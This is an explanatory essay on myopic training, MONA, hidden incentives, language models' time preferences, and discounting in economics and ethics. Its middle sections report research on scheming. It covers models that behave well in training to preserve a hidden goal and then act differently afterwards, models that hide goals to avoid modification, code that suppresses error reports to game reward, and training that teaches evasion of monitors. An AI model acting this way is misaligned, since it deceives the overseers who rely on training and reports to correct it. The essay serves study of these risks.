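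A shorter horizon is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible return, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also learn a long hack by accident if setting it up happens to earn reward within its horizon. When the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still influence the agent, because its present choice takes into account what it will do next, and training shapes that next action with rewards one step further on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than optimising for those rewards directly, but they can't prove it.

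In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. Training a model with ordinary reinforcement learning against an imperfect monitor can teach it to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

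### Short-sighted agents that act for the future

*Open Problems with Myopia* examines whether an agent that cares only about the present would actually ignore the future. In its main example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now to avoid the later loss, much as a deceptive system might behave well in training in order to be deployed. The essay therefore treats reliably pressing the button as the desired behavior.

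They describe several ways in which a short-sighted agent might hold back anyway:

- It may reason that its copies in other episodes think as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none does, each gets 0.
- It may not know when it is acting. Suppose that the loss of 10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose more than the 1 it gains.
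- It may simply have the goal of not pressing the button. It can pursue that goal one step at a time, without any thought for later.

The first of these depends on a disputed view of rational choice. An agent that considers only what its own action causes would press the button, because it cannot change an episode that is already over. The essay suggests building agents that always reason this way, but warns that they might modify themselves to reason differently, since other ways of reasoning do better in many situations.

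One commenter replied that common training methods already push reward-seeking agents in the narrower direction, because they reinforce individual actions. That would apply only if training included suitable situations. Methods that select between whole policies might instead favour cooperation over time. The third route is harder to rule out, because any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal. The essay expresses doubt that this route matters much in practice, because it identifies no easy way for training to produce such a goal.

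### Is approval safer than reward?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the whole approach in the 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. Farquhar and colleagues cite it for the risk that a model learns to pursue its own aims during training, whatever its horizon. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related concern that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning also make long-term goals more likely. This concern seems to apply to MONA, because its approval rewards steps that help in the long run.

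There is also a mathematical objection. For any approval function A, and any γ below 1, one can define the reward

R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ × the best expected approval available in the next state

An ordinary far-sighted agent trained on the reward R values each action at exactly its approval, A. For example, suppose an action has an approval of 10 and leads to a state where the best approval is 8. At γ = 0.9, its reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 7.2, and gets back to 10. For any behaviour that approval favours in a short-sighted agent, there is therefore a reward that would favour the same behaviour in a far-sighted one, so the definition of short-sighted training doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

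Defenders of approval can accept this and argue that people make less dangerous mistakes when they give approval than when they specify a reward. Suppose an agent's job is to gather berries. If it gets a reward of 1 per berry, seizing the neighbour's field is worthwhile, and a far-sighted agent will look for ways to do it. An overseer judging each step would presumably object as soon as the agent started to cut the fence. A takeover would succeed only if the overseer approved a series of steps that each look wrong.

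But an overseer who notices the agent cutting the fence could also penalise it under ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer's mistakes about different steps aren't independent either, because an overseer who wrongly believes that the final result will be wonderful will approve every step towards it. And to train a capable agent, the overseer has to approve steps because of where they lead, which can include steps that gain the agent power. The case for approval is therefore strongest when a harmful plan contains steps that look wrong regardless of where they lead.

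Keeping the overseer's judgement independent of the agent is difficult too. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it and approve it. One who doesn't read it is harder to manipulate but knows less about how it will affect readers. If that overseer rejects whatever is unclear, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

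## Do models trained on short episodes care only about the short term?

A short training horizon limits which consequences can affect a model's updates, but it doesn't directly limit which consequences the finished model will try to bring about. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence the future on that scale. Joe Carlsmith makes this comparison in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later.

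In one of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "get coins in the next ten minutes" or "get coins, whenever". As long as it has no chance to give up coins now for more later, both goals can lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. The goal without a time limit is a *beyond-episode goal*, one that concerns what happens after the episode in which the model acts.

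Whether a model's goals extend beyond the episode matters for safety. If seizing control of the reward process would take six months and episodes last a day, a model whose goals end with the episode has no reason to start. A model with a beyond-episode goal might have a reason, and might also behave well in training so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith illustrates this with a hypothetical robot that wants to go to place B while its trainers reward it for going to place A. The robot goes to A while they can still modify it, which gives it a perfect training record, and goes to B afterwards.

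### How long is an episode really?

Carlsmith warns that the unit a designer calls an episode, such as a conversation, may not match the period over which training responds to an action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, that period can be at most six months, because no update can depend on what happens after training ends. It may be much shorter, yet still longer than the designer's unit. For instance, when a language model is first trained to predict the next token of a text, training also rewards it for preparing to predict later tokens, because it can reuse computation from earlier ones.

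Developers can accidentally lengthen the period over which consequences affect a model's reward. Suppose a company rewards a coding model according to error logs and user reports from the first hour after its code goes live. The model can score well by writing good code or code that suppresses the error reports. Three months later, the company discovers the suppression, marks those attempts as failures and trains the model on them. The reward now depends on what people find out within three months. This discourages tampering, but the model still gets full reward if nobody notices the tampering in that time.

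Selection can have the same effect without any further training. Suppose 95 of 100 models have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them within the hour, while the other five have long-term goals and don't tamper because they expect to get caught eventually. A company that discards every model it catches tampering will keep the five with long-term goals.

### Hidden incentives

An agent can also come to influence later episodes when its discount factor γ is 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

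| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, later rewards shouldn't count, so a properly short-sighted agent defects. Krueger and colleagues counted an agent as failing the test if it mostly cooperated.

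REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, passed the test. Failures appeared when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of agents from the best-scoring 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but population-based training compared agents by their reward on the last step of the interval. On that step a habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −0.5, so it copied the cooperators. Large populations often failed the test, and short intervals made failure more likely.

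Failures occurred even at T = 1, where the selection process has no longer a time horizon than the agents do. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperation because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too, so it starts the current step in a better position.

Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can make the same mistake even without a population. At γ = 0, its estimate is roughly the average reward that has followed each action. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But agents tend to repeat their actions, so most defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most cooperations follow cooperations and earn 0. Cooperating can therefore get the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80%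 to 90% of the time.

To check that a longer timescale alone was enough, the team replaced the population with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was above 1.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that one agent's cooperation benefits the next agent to arrive. In most of these small tests, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with plain training. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing people an article changed their interests and their loyalty to the service. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further.

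These systems were tiny, and the REINFORCE agents in the dilemma had a single adjustable number. The experiments prove that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they can't show how often the problem arises in large models. They also show that an agent can influence later episodes without having a goal. An agent with one adjustable number can't represent the future or want to improve it, and cooperates because selection kept the agents that cooperated.

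Carlsmith points out that researchers also select among large models when they try several training methods and keep the best, though this outer loop probably exerts much weaker pressure than training itself. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot brings the most users back after a month is selecting for effects over a month, even if each training episode is a single conversation.

### Why a goal might outlast its episode

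Hidden incentives act through rewards that affect training, whether or not the designer realises it. Beyond-episode goals are harder to explain because nothing that happens after the episode can affect the training updates. Carlsmith's simplest explanation is that goals have no time limit by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire when the five minutes are up.

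If a model does learn a limit, it may not be measured in calendar time. During training, a model might learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens. Neither corresponds to a fixed amount of time, since a user may wait a week between messages. A goal that stayed within the episode during training could therefore extend far beyond it in use.

However, training penalises a goal that extends beyond the episode whenever pursuing it reduces reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing an open letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century, it fails the task. Developers can create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering the coin collector a few coins now or many after the episode, and penalising it for choosing to wait. Carlsmith thinks this could work well until the model understands how its training works. After that, a model whose goal is to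 collect coins indefinitely may take the few coins now, because revealing its goal would lead the developers to change it.

At that stage, training might favour long-term goals. A model that wants almost anything in the distant future has a reason to score well now, so that it survives unchanged. Few short-term goals give as strong a reason, apart from the goal of scoring well. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Carlsmith compares this with slightly adjusting the connections in a man's brain to make him devoted to the far future, when he mostly wants to spend time with his family. Making a model care about a slightly longer period may not help if it still can't escape modification within that period. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a change, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a system with so many parameters are unreliable.

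Some AI researchers expect that training on short tasks will usually produce systems with short-term goals. They argue that companies will mostly train AI on results they can measure soon, such as a faster website or the number of bugs found, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to judge a ten-year plan by its outcome. For example, one system would write code and another would test it, each with its own short-term objective. They also argue that a model whose goal is to find bugs has less to work out than one that must first reason that finding bugs will serve its plans for the next century, so training that rewards speed and accuracy should favour the simpler goal.

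This is a plausible account of ordinary commercial training, but such systems could still know a lot about the long term. Language models trained to predict one token at a time have learned a great deal about how wars, careers and companies develop over decades. Dividing the work also doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with measurements, since the tester and the coder can each mislead the people who score them.

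Neither side can settle this question by argument. Counting the goals that would produce good scores is inconclusive, as counting reward functions was in the theorems on power-seeking. The case for short-horizon systems also depends on developers continuing to want only short-term results, and they already want more than short-term results in one important respect.

### Harmlessness extends past the conversation

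Chatbot developers often train on single conversations, but they want models to care about harm that happens after the conversation ends. If a user asks for help with a bomb, the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith uses this example to argue that some safety training already pushes models towards goals that extend beyond the episode. People also want AI systems to avoid poisoning the drinking water a century from now, but developers can't run training long enough to observe whether a system does.

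A model could learn to refuse harmful requests in two ways. It might learn a rule about its own answers, such as never giving instructions for a bomb, or it might learn to want people not to get hurt, at any time. The rule requires no concern for the future. Carlsmith makes this point about honesty, which a model can value in its answers while being indifferent to their consequences.

The rule is safer in one way, because it gives the model no reason to scheme for the future. But it applies only to the acts it lists. A rule against giving bomb instructions wouldn't stop the agent at the pumping station from flooding the fifth station 200 steps later. Concern for the people downstream would stop the agent if it knew about them, but that concern could also give the agent a reason to resist retraining that would make it ignore them.

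Carlsmith sees a risk that using short-term ratings to train a model for good long-term results will instill the wrong long-term goal. A rater may be able to tell that a business plan will probably succeed within three years without seeing that it will also harm outsiders. A model whose goal is profit would then get the same ratings as one whose goal is profit without the harm. A reward given after three years could separate the two, provided that someone measured the harm. Carlsmith also suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because they give a model more practice in thinking about the future, though he calls part of this intuition very hazy.

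Developers could avoid some of the risk by keeping long-term goals out of models that don't need them. Much safety research consists of short tasks with checkable results, such as finding a bug or running a small experiment. Models without long-term goals could do these tasks while people consider the long-term effects, as the overseer does in MONA.

### How steeply do language models discount money?

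Researchers have tried to measure language models' attitudes to time with the questions that psychologists ask people: would you prefer $50 today or $80 in two months? In people, the answers usually fit *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an amount A after a delay of D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

today. A larger k means steeper discounting. At k = 0.013 per day, money a year away keeps 1/(1 + 0.013 × 365), or about 0.17 of its value. At k = 0.005, it keeps about 0.35.

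Multiplying by γ at every step, by contrast, produces *exponential* discounting. A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then flattens out. At k = 0.013, money ten years away is still worth 2% of its face value. Under an exponential curve that also falls to 17% after one year, the same money would be worth about one forty-millionth of its face value.

Hyperbolic discounting can also make a decision-maker reverse its plans. At k = 0.013, $150 in 60 days is worth $84 today, so $100 now looks better. If both payments are a year further away, the $100 is worth $17 and the $150 is worth $23, so waiting for the $150 looks better. Once that year has passed, the $100 looks better again. Under exponential discounting, delaying both payments by the same length of time never changes the choice.

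*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model would value the same as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for instance, the delay had halved the money's value. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential fit got worse.

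Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The curve's hyperbolic shape alone doesn't establish this, because such a curve can be very steep if k is large. Models also learn from human writing, so a curve that resembles people's may be partly imitation. The main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to yield a curve, so the trend covers only models that behaved as if they had a stable preference.

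### One model, several discount rates

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. They report that the models' values of k were 3 to 8 times lower than the human figure of 0.013. The factor of 3 comes from a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, playing a heroin user. Without that role, the models discounted about 5 to 8 times less steeply than people.

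The same researchers then tried another method. They kept changing the later sum in each question until the model's answer flipped, up to 20 times the immediate sum. For Qwen3-4B this gave a median k seven times higher than the questionnaire did:

| | k per day | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $52 |
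| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B, flip points (median) | 0.018 | $13 |

So Qwen3-4B is far more patient than people by one method and slightly less patient by the other. Some individual answers were even stranger. When Qwen3-4B reasoned aloud, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. A larger version, Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, and said the delay might help with impulse control.

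Models showed similar confusion in a test with deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, often with a date by which the money was needed. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time, but most models did not reliably choose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the team studied most closely, picked the late payment about half the time, and its answer depended almost entirely on which option was listed first.

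Leading models of the time, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The paper attributes the Claude models' success to a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", rather than to reasoning. But the late payment arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. The questions with no deadline provide better evidence of shallow reasoning. On those, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the late payment every time when it was listed second and only 23% of the time when it was listed first.

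Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted such preferences by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold. In free writing, adding the pattern moved the model from dealing with emergencies towards strategy, but adding it more strongly degraded the text. The result suggests that something inside this model influences how it writes about time, and that developers might one day monitor that feature, but the evidence comes from one small model.

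Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned before answering, accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait. No positive k in the hyperbolic formula can produce this pattern, because the extra payment needed to make waiting worthwhile is kD times the immediate sum, which grows with the delay D. At k = 0.005, for example, it is 50% of the immediate sum for 100 days and 100% for 200 days. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern but discounted only weakly over short delays.

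These findings conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues excluded the inconsistent models, while the other two teams examined small models that are often inconsistent. The studies also differed in their prompts, the curves they fitted, and whether the models reasoned before answering. Larger models probably give more regular answers, and Qwen3-4B probably has no single discount rate to measure.

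Even regular answers can change with the instructions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' choices changed between prompts that emphasised the future and prompts that emphasised the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt emphasised the future. This is useful in an assistant that should adapt to its user, but it means a measured k partly depends on the prompt.

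### Why choices about money are weak evidence

People may prefer money now because they have rent to pay, doubt that the later payment will come, or plan to invest it. A language model never receives the $1,000, so it has none of these reasons unless it is imitating a person who does. The heroin-user prompts show how much its answers can depend on whom it imitates.

A preference for early payment is also weak evidence of how much someone cares about later harm. Someone who would rather have $1,000 today than $1,500 next year may still think an injury next year matters as much as one today. The questions are about when the decision-maker gets paid, whereas the harm at the pumping station falls on other people.

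The prompt also gives the model both outcomes, the delay and an explicit choice between them. An agent that is fixing a database or running a pump has to notice for itself that its action will have a delayed effect, predict that effect, and then give up some progress on its task to prevent it. A model could be very patient in the questionnaire and still fail at any of these steps. Stated preferences don't fully predict a model's answers to open-ended questions either. When Mazeika and colleagues asked such questions, the largest models named the outcome they had ranked highest only a little over 60% of the time.

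Most importantly, a patient answer doesn't show that a model has goals beyond the episode. Training rewards a chatbot for giving sensible financial advice within the conversation, and waiting for a much larger guaranteed sum is often sensible. A model that cares about nothing after the conversation could therefore give the same answers as one with goals for the next century.

Carlsmith's coin test addresses the question more directly, because the model has to give up reward in the present episode to get something after it. Researchers could adapt the test for office agents by making a careless shortcut cause damage an hour, a week or a year later, and measuring how much task reward the agent gives up to avoid the damage. They would have to vary whether the agent expects anyone to check, since it might prevent the damage only to avoid a penalty. Even then, a model that recognises the test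 could behave in whatever way best protects its goals.

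## Should distant consequences count for less?

Someone choosing between $50 today and $80 in two months is deciding about their own money, but governments make the same kind of choice on behalf of other people. If a ministry builds a sea wall, today's taxpayers pay for it, and many of the people it will protect are not yet born. To compare present costs with future benefits, economists use a *discount rate*, the percentage by which the weight of a cost or benefit falls with each year of delay.

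The standard formula goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person. At 2% a year, people will be about twice as rich in 35 years. The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. To someone twice as rich, the dollar is worth half as much if η = 1 and a quarter as much if η = 2. The product ηg is the yearly rate at which growth alone reduces the value of an extra dollar.

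The remaining term, δ, is the rate of *pure time preference*, the rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. It applies to wellbeing itself, so it would remain even if nobody ever got richer. As the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) explains in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, the total, r, is the lowest safe return a project must earn to justify taking consumption from people today.

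### Stern and Nordhaus

In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for deep cuts in emissions soon. The Yale economist William Nordhaus recommended starting gently and tightening later. Most of the disagreement came from their discount rates. The table uses round averages for growth, and its last two rows swap the values of δ.

| | δ | η | g | r | Weight today of a $1 million harm in 100 years |
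|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |

The same harm weighs 53 times as much under Stern's parameters as under Nordhaus's. Most of the attention in this dispute goes to pure time preference (δ), which accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates. The rest comes from η and g. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, and his δ of 0.1% represents the assumed yearly chance that humanity dies out.

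Nordhaus chose values that make the formula match the returns investors actually earn, and he described Stern's impartiality between generations as a product of British utilitarianism. Mogensen points out that John Rawls, perhaps utilitarianism's best-known critic, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. Using market returns involves an ethical choice too. In a paper on description and prescription in discounting, Seth Baum argues that anyone who measures society's discount rate must first decide who belongs to society. Market rates leave out the preferences of people born in 2150, who can't save or borrow today.

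A high η has awkward implications for the present, too. At η = 3, a dollar is worth 5³ = 125 times as much to someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as it is to the rich person. A government could take money from the rich person, lose 99% of it in the transfer, and still do good by giving the rest to the poorer one. Stern and a co-author asked Nordhaus whether he favoured redistribution on that scale. At η = 2, the government could still lose up to 96%. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, would set η by measurement and use δ to reflect any concern for equality between generations.

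### Separating the reasons for discounting

A single discount rate can combine several reasons, and they don't all apply to the same effects. If people in the future are richer, for example, losing a dollar will matter less to them, but breaking a leg will be just as painful. Until October 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials, therefore left growth out of the rate for effects on life and health, making it 1.5% instead of 3.5%. At those rates, a health benefit 30 years away kept 64% of its weight, while other benefits kept 36%.

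This reason also depends on growth continuing. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, with η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, then r is −0.9%, and a $1 million harm in 100 years counts for about $2.5 million. Even with growth, some people in the future will be poor, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that their contemporaries' wealth does not justify discounting their interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries will be better able to help them than anyone alive now.

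Distant consequences may also count for less because humanity might not survive to experience them. At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving for a century and a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years. Discounting for this risk resembles reading γ as a survival rate and has a similar limit, which is that the rate should include only the background risk. If a policy makes extinction more likely, analysts have to count everything that would be lost as a harm of the policy.

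Another reason to count distant consequences for less is opportunity cost. At a return of 5.5%, $4,700 invested now grows to about $1 million in 100 years, so spending more than that to prevent a $1 million loss looks wasteful. The argument works if somebody invests the money, leaves it alone for a century and then pays the victims, and if money can make up for what they lost. It is therefore much stronger for a damaged warehouse than for a death.

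Predictions also tend to get less reliable with distance. The sensible way to account for this is to multiply each effect by its probability, which doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year. For example, a steel container of dangerous waste becomes more likely to leak as it ages.

The discounting that remains after these adjustments is pure time preference. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, someone's wellbeing a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as the same wellbeing today. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", though Beard and Kaczmarek also quote another remark in which he seemed content to discount the end of the world to almost nothing.

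These reasons are easy to confuse. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, criticises people who prioritise the far future in AI policy for wanting a discount rate of zero. It defends discounting as an allowance for inflation, opportunity cost and the risk that an effect never happens. But someone who rejects pure time preference can still allow for opportunity cost and risk, and Stern's rate was 1.4%, not zero. Inflation is separate, and HM Treasury tells officials to remove it before they discount. The commentary's objection to letting one speculative disaster crowd out pandemics and climate change is stronger, but it concerns probabilities and priorities more than time.

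### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next two centuries, so nobody knows the right discount rate. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is itself a reason to use a lower rate for more distant effects. Suppose that the right rate is either 1% or 7% forever, with equal probability. The tempting shortcut is to use the average, 4%. Weitzman instead averaged the weights that the two rates produce:

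| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 300 years | 0.051 | almost 0 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

If the right annual discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a $1 million harm in 100 years has an average present value of about $185,000, compared with about $20,000 at a steady 4%. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% case, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing after a century. Over longer periods, the effective discount rate approaches the lowest rate that has any chance of being right.

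The argument holds only if the uncertainty is lasting. If a new rate were drawn at random every year, every possible future would contain a mix of high and low rates, and the appropriate rate would stay at 3.9%.

Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out in 2004 that the rate rises with time if it is calculated from what a dollar invested today will be worth in the future. After 100 years, that dollar will be worth about $435 on average, because the 7% case dominates the average. This corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman later showed that the two calculations agree once they allow for how people adjust their saving and for how much a dollar is worth in each possible future. The rate then falls with time, as Weitzman had said.

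A discount rate that falls over time can make a government reverse its plans, much as hyperbolic discounting does. The reversal is not irrational if the government made it because it learned which rate was right, but it is harder to defend if the government only restarted the same schedule of rates at year zero for each new appraisal.

### Distance in time and distance in space

Weitzman's argument is about how to discount when r is uncertain, not whether r should include pure time preference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues against including it mainly by comparing time with space. If someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger, the distance is no excuse. Parfit thought the same holds for a stranger distant in time. People far away are often harder to help and less closely tied to us, but we take those facts into account directly, and nobody proposes to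 discount harm by some percentage per yard. Parfit saw no reason to treat delay differently.

In 1992, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh about 440 million deaths today.

The comparison between distance in time and distance in space has limits. People on the other side of the world can protest, trade and retaliate, while people in 2200 can do nothing to us. This makes future people easier to neglect, but it's hard to see why it would make neglecting them right. Some philosophers also dispute the premise that distance in space doesn't matter morally. Frances Kamm, for instance, has argued that it can affect how much we owe someone.

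### Two defences of time preference

The political philosopher Simon Caney objects to pure time preference because he thinks a person's place in time doesn't make them more or less deserving. Mogensen thinks this overlooks relationships. A man can care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. Similarly, Mogensen argues, the next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, and we may care less about each generation as the family tie weakens. He calls this *discounting for kinship*.

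Parfit doubted that special relationships matter when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen responds with an example in which someone could divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The case against diverting it is much stronger if that one person is the decision-maker's own child.

But Mogensen accepts Parfit's other objection, that we should never care less about our descendants than about strangers alive today. This rules out a constant discount rate. At 1.5% a year, someone living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as someone alive today. That ratio makes sense only for people who would value one of their own above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At 1.5% a year, it falls to that level after about 417 years.

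Kinship also ties each person only to their own descendants. A childless Norwegian may be equally unrelated to a Bangladeshi alive today and one born in 2150, so kinship gives the Norwegian no reason to discount the later one. Mogensen's solution is to consider decisions that humanity makes together, about climate change or perhaps about dangerous biotechnology or AI. All future people are descendants of the people now alive, taken as a group. He compares this to two mothers who see their two children and a stranger drowning and can together save two of the three. Together they have most reason to save the children, although neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Mogensen's solution depends on who exactly belongs to this worldwide group and how it could have reasons that its members lack, and he leaves both questions open.

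Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with would save the 5,000. Any discount rate above 0.26% a year favors that choice, so the intuition is compatible with very mild discounting.

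Survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution 100 years from now to be as bad as one next year. But the median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Lloyd argues that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. He also reports Frederick's worry that offering such a trade may lead respondents to think that later lives should count for less.

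Lloyd explains why time would matter by considering the region of events that a person can still influence, which is limited by the speed of light. The woman in the bunker and the people in the nearer town can all influence the next 70 years, while the people in the other town will face decisions only after those years have passed. Lloyd suggests that sharing a region of responsibility can create special duties, as friendship or nationality does. This also gives him a reply to the comparison with space, because two people whom someone could save at the same future moment share the same amount of this region with the rescuer, however far away they are.

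The explanation has gaps. Lloyd says he doesn't yet know how best to define the amount of overlap, since space and time may have no bounds. Animals and infants have no duties and therefore no such region, so nearness in time can't strengthen our duties to them. And it isn't obvious why two strangers should owe each other more because they could influence the same events.

Lloyd also rejects a constant discount rate, because no delay could justify saving one person today over a billion later. He argues that the weight given to later consequences must level off above zero, even though this means duties can reverse as time passes. He compares such a reversal to a man who owes his first wife lasting support for her museum and would later owe his second wife the same money for her cancer research.

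Both defences therefore support something much weaker than compound discounting, and neither prevents the interests of a very large future population from outweighing those of people alive today. Lloyd quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 10¹⁵ people are still to come, on average across possible futures. At Mogensen's floor of 1/500, they would count for as much as two trillion people today.

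The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference, the present generation should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. Parfit had already rejected this kind of argument for pure time preference in 1984. He thought that if so large a sacrifice is too much to ask, we should say so directly rather than pretend that benefits matter less because they come later.

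### Damage at home and abroad

Baum wrote his doctoral dissertation on spatial discounting. He defines the term broadly as comparing gains and losses in different places, so it includes treating every place equally.

Analysts who use η to give less weight to a dollar lost by richer people in the future should, to be consistent, also use it to give more weight to a dollar lost by poorer people abroad today. At η = 2, a dollar lost by someone with a fifth of the average American's income would count 25 times as much as a dollar lost by the average American.

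Official practice has been inconsistent even within one country. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), written for the British Treasury, found that the Treasury's guidance used 1.0 for η across time but 1.3 for the similar number used to compare richer and poorer people alive now. It recommended 1.25 for both.

Governments more often exclude consequences outside their borders than discount them by distance, which they rarely do. In the United States, Circular A-4 contains the main instructions for analysing regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, the 2003 version tells agencies to focus on domestic effects. Under a strict reading, a flood in Honolulu counts in full, while a flood in Tijuana, just across the border from San Diego, doesn't count at all. This is closer to horizon truncation than to a spatial discount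 factor.

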